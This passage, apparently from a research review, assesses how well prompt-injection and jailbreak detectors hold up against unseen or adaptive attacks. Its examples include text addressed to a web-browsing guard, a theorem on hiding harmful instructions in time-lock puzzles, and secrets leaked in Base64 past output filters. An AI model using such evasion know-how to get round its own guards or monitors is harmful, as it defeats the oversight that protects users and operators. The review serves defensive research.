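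*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector for queries that try to extract an application's hidden instructions. The researchers left each of four attack families out of training in turn, and the detector caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average with no false positives. Each test had about 2,000 prompts, half of them attacks, so the detector missed one attack in one test and none in the other three.

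This is evidence that hardening can transfer to an unseen attack family, but two features made the test easier. All four families have the same goal, so the detector had already trained on attacks with the missing family's goal, even if not its wording. The benign test prompts also came from the same pool as the benign training prompts, so a detector that had only learned to recognize that pool and flag everything else would have scored just as well.

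### New sources of data

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, measured how much a detector's score depends on training with prompts from the same datasets it is tested on. He collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, covering injections, jailbreaks, harmful requests and ordinary text, and trained a probe on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The probe's ranking score was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing. It fell to 0.912 when he held out one whole dataset at a time for testing. The scores of three other models fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 points under the same change.

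The loss varied widely by dataset. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama classifier caught 98.9% of the held-out attacks from InjecAgent, which plants injections in tool results, but only 71.4% of those from LLMail-Inject. It also wrongly flagged 17.4% of the emails in the Enron corpus when trained without that corpus. The same kind of classifier built on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks, so a good held-out score for one model is weak evidence that another will do well.

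Eleven of the 17 datasets in the main test (Fomin merged two of the 18) contained only malicious or only benign prompts, so recognizing a prompt's source was often enough to label it correctly. A separate classifier using the same activations identified the correct source dataset for 89.1% of prompts. Fomin then tried seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the datasets or removing the directions in the activations that identify them. They changed average held-out accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, and none closed the gap.

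He also left out whole categories of attack, which comes closer to a held-out-family test:

| Category | Accuracy, one dataset left out | Accuracy, whole category left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign texts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

For indirect injections, removing the whole category from training lowered accuracy by less than one point more than removing a single dataset. Accuracy was only 62.3% to begin with, so the small difference probably means that the other injection datasets had taught the classifier little about the missing one, rather than that it transferred well from other kinds of attack. On the LLMail-Inject attacks, accuracy rose by 9.9 points when the other two injection datasets were also removed.

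Smaller tests support the same conclusion. Munirathinam's detector, which looks for abrupt changes in writing style, scored an F1 of 1.000 on his own synthetic benchmark. Its F1 was zero on 50 business documents that he had not used to design it, 30 of which contained paraphrased injections. The style detector, a second new detector and his older pattern rules together caught 73.3% of the injections. Their reported F1 of 0.815 implies that they also flagged about two of the 20 harmless documents.

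Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found a larger drop in safety guards, which are not injection detectors. Of ten guards, Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%, but it scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks and 33.8% on new ones. These figures imply that about nine tenths of the 1,445 prompts were public, which leaves roughly 145 new ones. Young suspects that the guards had trained on some of the public prompts. The new prompts may also have been harder, and an accuracy comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

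### A family aimed at the detector itself

*WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest before-and-after test of one attack family missing from the training data. It presents a guard for AI agents that browse the web, which checks a page's HTML and a screenshot of the page for injections. After training on 177,585 examples from 709 web addresses and 10 simulated platforms, both the 0.8-billion-parameter and 2-billion-parameter versions caught at least 98.6% of the attacks in each of five test sets.

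The researchers then added text addressed to the guard itself, a kind of attack missing from that training data. The table shows average recall over the five test sets, before and after further training on 10,500 such attacks and 10,500 benign examples.

| Where the added text appeared | 0.8 billion, before | 2 billion, before | Both sizes, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HTML | 62.2% | 69.0% | 100% |
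| Screenshot | 89.1% | 77.1% | 100% |
| Both | 65.8% | 41.3% | 100% |

A very large and varied training set had left one attack family almost uncovered, and the larger guard was not consistently safer. Training on about 10,000 examples then closed the gap, even on wordings absent from training. But the researchers had already identified that family by then, so the result shows how few examples a repair can take once the weakness is known.

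### Transfer between kinds of attack

Retraining against one kind of attack might happen to help against others. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tests this on retrievers, which find passages relevant to a search query; rerankers, which sort those passages; and reward models, which grade a chatbot's answers. These models resemble injection detectors in that they take a text and return a single score, but the study did not include any injection detectors.

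Three attacks repeatedly edit an existing text until its score rises far enough. The simplest changes characters and words at random. The second uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to swap, and the third uses a language model to propose plausible replacements. Each attack runs for at most 512 steps, and at each step the attacker scores up to 256 candidates and keeps the best.

Two further attacks, which the researchers call content injection, insert text. One adds an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage and succeeds if the score goes up. The other copies the search query into an irrelevant passage to push it to first place. Neither contains an instruction for a model to follow, so neither is prompt injection.

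The table gives results for the rerankers at medium training strength. The rerankers are built on the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3. The first three numeric columns show average steps to success, counting a failed search as 512, so higher is better for the defender.

| Training | Random edits, steps | Gradient-guided swaps, steps | Plausible swaps, steps | Sentence insertions that worked | Query insertions that worked |
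| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1% | 3.08% |
| Random edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% | 3.05% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% | 2.96% |
| Small shifts to the token vectors | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1% | 3.29% |
| Content injection | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.20% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 114 | 55 | 88 | 21.1% | 2.57% |
| All except paraphrases | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.32% | 0.03% |

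Training against one kind of edit helped against the other two, which also change existing words, but gave no useful protection against insertions. Training against insertions nearly eliminated successful insertions but made all three kinds of edit slightly easier. Reward models were a partial exception, since training them against insertions raised the average number of steps for random edits from 98 to 163 and for gradient-guided swaps from 94 to 142.

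Paraphrase training was weak almost everywhere, which is discouraging for detectors because retraining is the main hope against reworded attacks. But the comparison is loose, because Tamber and colleagues trained each model to give a text and its paraphrase similar scores, whereas a detector would train on reworded attacks labelled as malicious.

Training on several kinds of adversarial data at once kept most of the gain from each specialized method and did not reduce average performance on the models' ordinary tasks. The rerankers were still vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying. Within 512 steps, the three editing attacks succeeded against the combined version 80.8%, 94.5% and 92.4% of the time. But the training did make attacks take more work. Gradient-guided swaps needed about 16,000 scored candidates against the reranker without adversarial training and about 39,000 against the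 combined one. An attacker who can see every score and try without limit can probably manage that, but the extra work matters more to one who learns only whether a text got through and loses the account after a dozen failures.

### Attacking the hardened detector again

Cao and colleagues also ran an adaptive re-test. The last stage of their training was a closed loop like the one described earlier, in which Gemini 3 Flash both wrote and checked the attacks. The attacker had access to the guard's reasoning and a memory of what had worked before, and it got five tries per example. For the re-test, they ran the same attacking program on web addresses and platforms it had not used in training, with ten tries instead of five.

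| Guard | Goals reached within 10 tries, before | Goals reached within 10 tries, after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 billion parameters | 28.75% | 5.62% |
| 2 billion parameters | 21.88% | 3.12% |

If every try had the same independent chance of success, the attacker would need about 30 tries per success against the smaller guard before this stage and about 170 after it. Against the larger guard, the attacker would need about 40 before and 315 after. These estimates are rough, since some goals are surely easier than others. The percentages fit a test of 160 goals, in which case the attacker would have succeeded after this stage on only nine goals against the smaller guard and five against the larger.

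This is a measured increase in the effort a fresh attacker needs, which HASTE, for instance, never tested. But the attacks in training and testing came from the same program and the same language model, Gemini 3 Flash, so the guard may have learned that model's habits. The comparison also omits the earlier guard's false-positive rate, so part of the gain could come from the new guard being stricter. The finished guard raised few false alarms, flagging between 0.20% and 0.35% of steps in a benchmark of ordinary web tasks.

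The researchers tested WARD on an attack further from its training, taken from *PIArena*, in which GPT-5.1 rewrote injections over up to five generations. The test used 1,700 texts from 13 datasets, covering tasks such as question answering and summarization. About 3% of the attacks succeeded against either size of WARD, compared with 45.7% against DataSentinel and 92.1% against the first Prompt Guard. This is the best evidence here that a trained guard can withstand an unfamiliar adaptive attacker. It doesn't show what the adaptive training contributed, because the researchers didn't run the same attack on WARD before that training. They also give no false-positive rate for the 13 datasets, which look nothing like the web pages in WARD's training, so WARD may be flagging unfamiliar documents in general.

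The protected model shows the same gradual loss of protection as attacks move away from training. *TRACER* (2026) describes a way to train a model to resist injections in retrieved documents, and reports how often attacks succeeded in four tests:

| Attacks | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original templates | 65.5% | 6.1% |
| Paraphrases kept out of training | 62.7% | 10.0% |
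| Attacks escalated to suit retrieved documents | 68.8% | 18.1% |
| Attacks aimed at the trained behaviour | 70.0% | 23.8% |

Adversarial training still cut attack success by two thirds in the hardest test. But an attacker who knew what the detector had learned from that training succeeded about four times as often as one who reused the original templates. A static test would have measured only the 6.1% success rate of the reused templates.

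### The case that the race cannot end

The argument that hardening can never finish has a mathematical version. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch et al., 2025) studies a filter that accepts or rejects prompts before they reach a language model. The filter's designers can experiment with the model during training, but the deployed filter has no access to the model's internals.

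Their main theorem starts from a program G that writes innocent prompts. G has to be able to write many different ones (the technical term is high entropy). The theorem then says that there are an adversarial program G′, about as fast as G, and a language model M′ such that prompts from G′ can make M′ produce harmful output. No filter that runs significantly faster than M′ can tell the prompts of G′ from those of G. In symbols, for every such filter,

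|Pr(filter blocks a prompt from G′) − Pr(filter blocks a prompt from G)| ≤ ε,

where ε is too small to matter. The first probability is the filter's recall and the second its false-positive rate. A fast filter that blocks 1% of innocent prompts would therefore catch barely more than 1% of the attacks, and no amount of retraining would change this.

The proof depends on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool from the 1990s. A sender can make such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a set amount of computation that nobody can shorten. In the proof, the adversarial prompt hides a harmful instruction in a puzzle that the language model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. Cryptographers believe such puzzles exist, though nobody has proved it.

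A decoder fixes a failure on Base64, but the theorem concerns text that the filter lacks the compute to interpret. That text also looks innocent enough that the filter cannot just refuse everything it fails to interpret.

The theorem does not cover a filter as powerful as the protected model, although Ball and colleagues point out that an operator who trusted such a filter could use it in place of the model. More important, the theorem shows only that some models are impossible to protect this way. The proof constructs one such model, M′, and the researchers grant that its behaviour may be contrived. The proof does not show that an ordinary chatbot would find and solve a puzzle hidden in its input. Other versions of the theorem in the paper apply even to much slower filters, but in those the model shares a secret with the attacker or has a public key that the attacker uses.

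Ball and colleagues defend contrived examples by pointing to cryptography, where theoretical weaknesses have sometimes become real attacks. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a flaw that had seemed only theoretical. The example is a reason to take the theorem seriously, but it cannot show how often such flaws lead to real attacks.

Another of their results applies to filters that rewrite a prompt instead of rejecting it, as normalization and paraphrasing do. It relies on watermarks, hidden statistical marks in text written by a language model. If a watermark survives a certain class of edits, then for some model there are adversarial prompts that survive any efficient filter restricted to those edits. The result will cover more kinds of rewriting as researchers invent stronger watermarks.

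Practical tests point in the same direction. Fairoze and colleagues reported later in 2025 that attackers could exploit the difference in computing power between guard and model against commercial chatbots. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and injections and reports that adaptive attacks got past them. These findings show that published defences fail against determined attackers, but the WARD re-test suggests that some repairs still make attacks take several times more effort.

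### Hardening as maintenance

A developer who expects new attack families to keep appearing can aim to repair the detector quickly. Suppose a new family appears every T days, and the developer has a retrained detector r days after the family's first use. The newest family then gets through for a fraction r/T of the time, which is 10% if T = 30 and r = 3. The r days include the time it takes to notice the first missed attack, which may well be longer than the retraining.

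Peng and colleagues tested quick repair against jailbreaks in 2024, calling it rapid response. A language model writes many variations on the few jailbreaks the defender has observed, and the defender fine-tunes an input classifier on those variations. After the defender had seen one example of each jailbreak strategy, the best version reduced attack success by a factor of more than 240 on further attacks of the same kind, and by a factor of more than 15 on altered variants. The classifier had an example of every strategy to learn from, so the result supports fast repair but doesn't measure resistance to a strategy before its first example arrives.

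Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, from 2025, are meant to catch attacks before anyone has collected examples of them. A language model generates training data from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and classifiers trained on that data screen both the user's input and the protected model's output. Anthropic reported that testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours on an early version without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one approach that works on most forbidden questions. That version refused too many harmless requests. A later version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by about 24%.

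Anthropic opened the later version to the public for a week in February 2025. Four participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The classifiers made attacks take much more effort, but enough people working at once still found one that succeeded. A 2026 successor focuses on reducing the compute needed to run the classifiers. The method is also harder to apply to prompt injection, because the list covers forbidden subjects, such as chemical weapons, which an injection need not mention. A list for injections would have to specify who may give which instructions, and a detector that scores a single string often cannot determine who wrote it.

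Google and OpenAI describe similar continuing programmes. In 2025 Google described automated attacks on its Gemini models, which it reruns as the models change and uses as training data. OpenAI described an attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that searches for injections against the agent in its Atlas browser so that the company can train new versions of the agent on them. OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and doesn't expect to solve it completely. Both programmes suggest that large companies consider repeated attack and retraining worthwhile, but they mainly harden the protected model, so they are only weak evidence of how much a separate detector would gain.

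### Filtering the output instead

If input defenses can't be permanently fixed, a defender can check the model's output. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches. Most of the team works at Swept AI, a company that sells security testing. They gave a chatbot a system prompt containing three secrets, such as an access code, and built an automated attacker to extract them. In each of up to 500 rounds, the attacker sent ten messages, kept the five that came closest to succeeding, rewrote them and tried new strategies. The chatbot and the attacker both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

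The input defence had two layers, a list of patterns and a language model that screened for injections. The output defence was a few lines of ordinary code that blocked any reply containing pieces of the system prompt. The table shows the round by which all three secrets had leaked under each defence.

| Defence | Round of the full leak |
| --- | --- |
| Input sanitization | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
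| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Ranking the system prompt above the user | 247 |
| Security rules at the start and end of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filtering | None in 500 |

None of these defences had leaked everything after 25 rounds, so a short test would have made the input defence look fairly effective, but it failed after at most 390 messages. The order of the first two rows means little because each failure comes from a single reported campaign. The screening model was a general model with instructions, and a detector retrained on disguised attacks might have lasted longer.

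Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks with output filtering. They ran output filtering alone three times and all the defences combined three times, with 5,000 attacks in each run, so the 15,000 is presumably the count for each set-up. When they removed the output filter from the combination, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, though never a secret.

The researchers attribute the difference to the size of the problem. An input filter has to catch every way of asking for a secret, while an output filter only has to recognize three known strings. This reliance on known strings also limits the result. The filter blocks replies that contain pieces of the system prompt, and the scoring counts a leak only when a reply contains the secrets, the chatbot's name or a run of seven or more words from that prompt. A reply that encoded a secret in Base64 or described it in other words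 would pass the filter and not be counted as a leak. The test therefore could not have detected the leaks that the filter was most likely to miss. The researchers acknowledge this in part when they propose adding a check for encoded and reworded disclosures.

The approach also needs a list of what to protect. An access code is easy to list, but if an injected instruction makes an email assistant forward a private message, a filter for known secrets would miss it because nobody had listed the message in advance.
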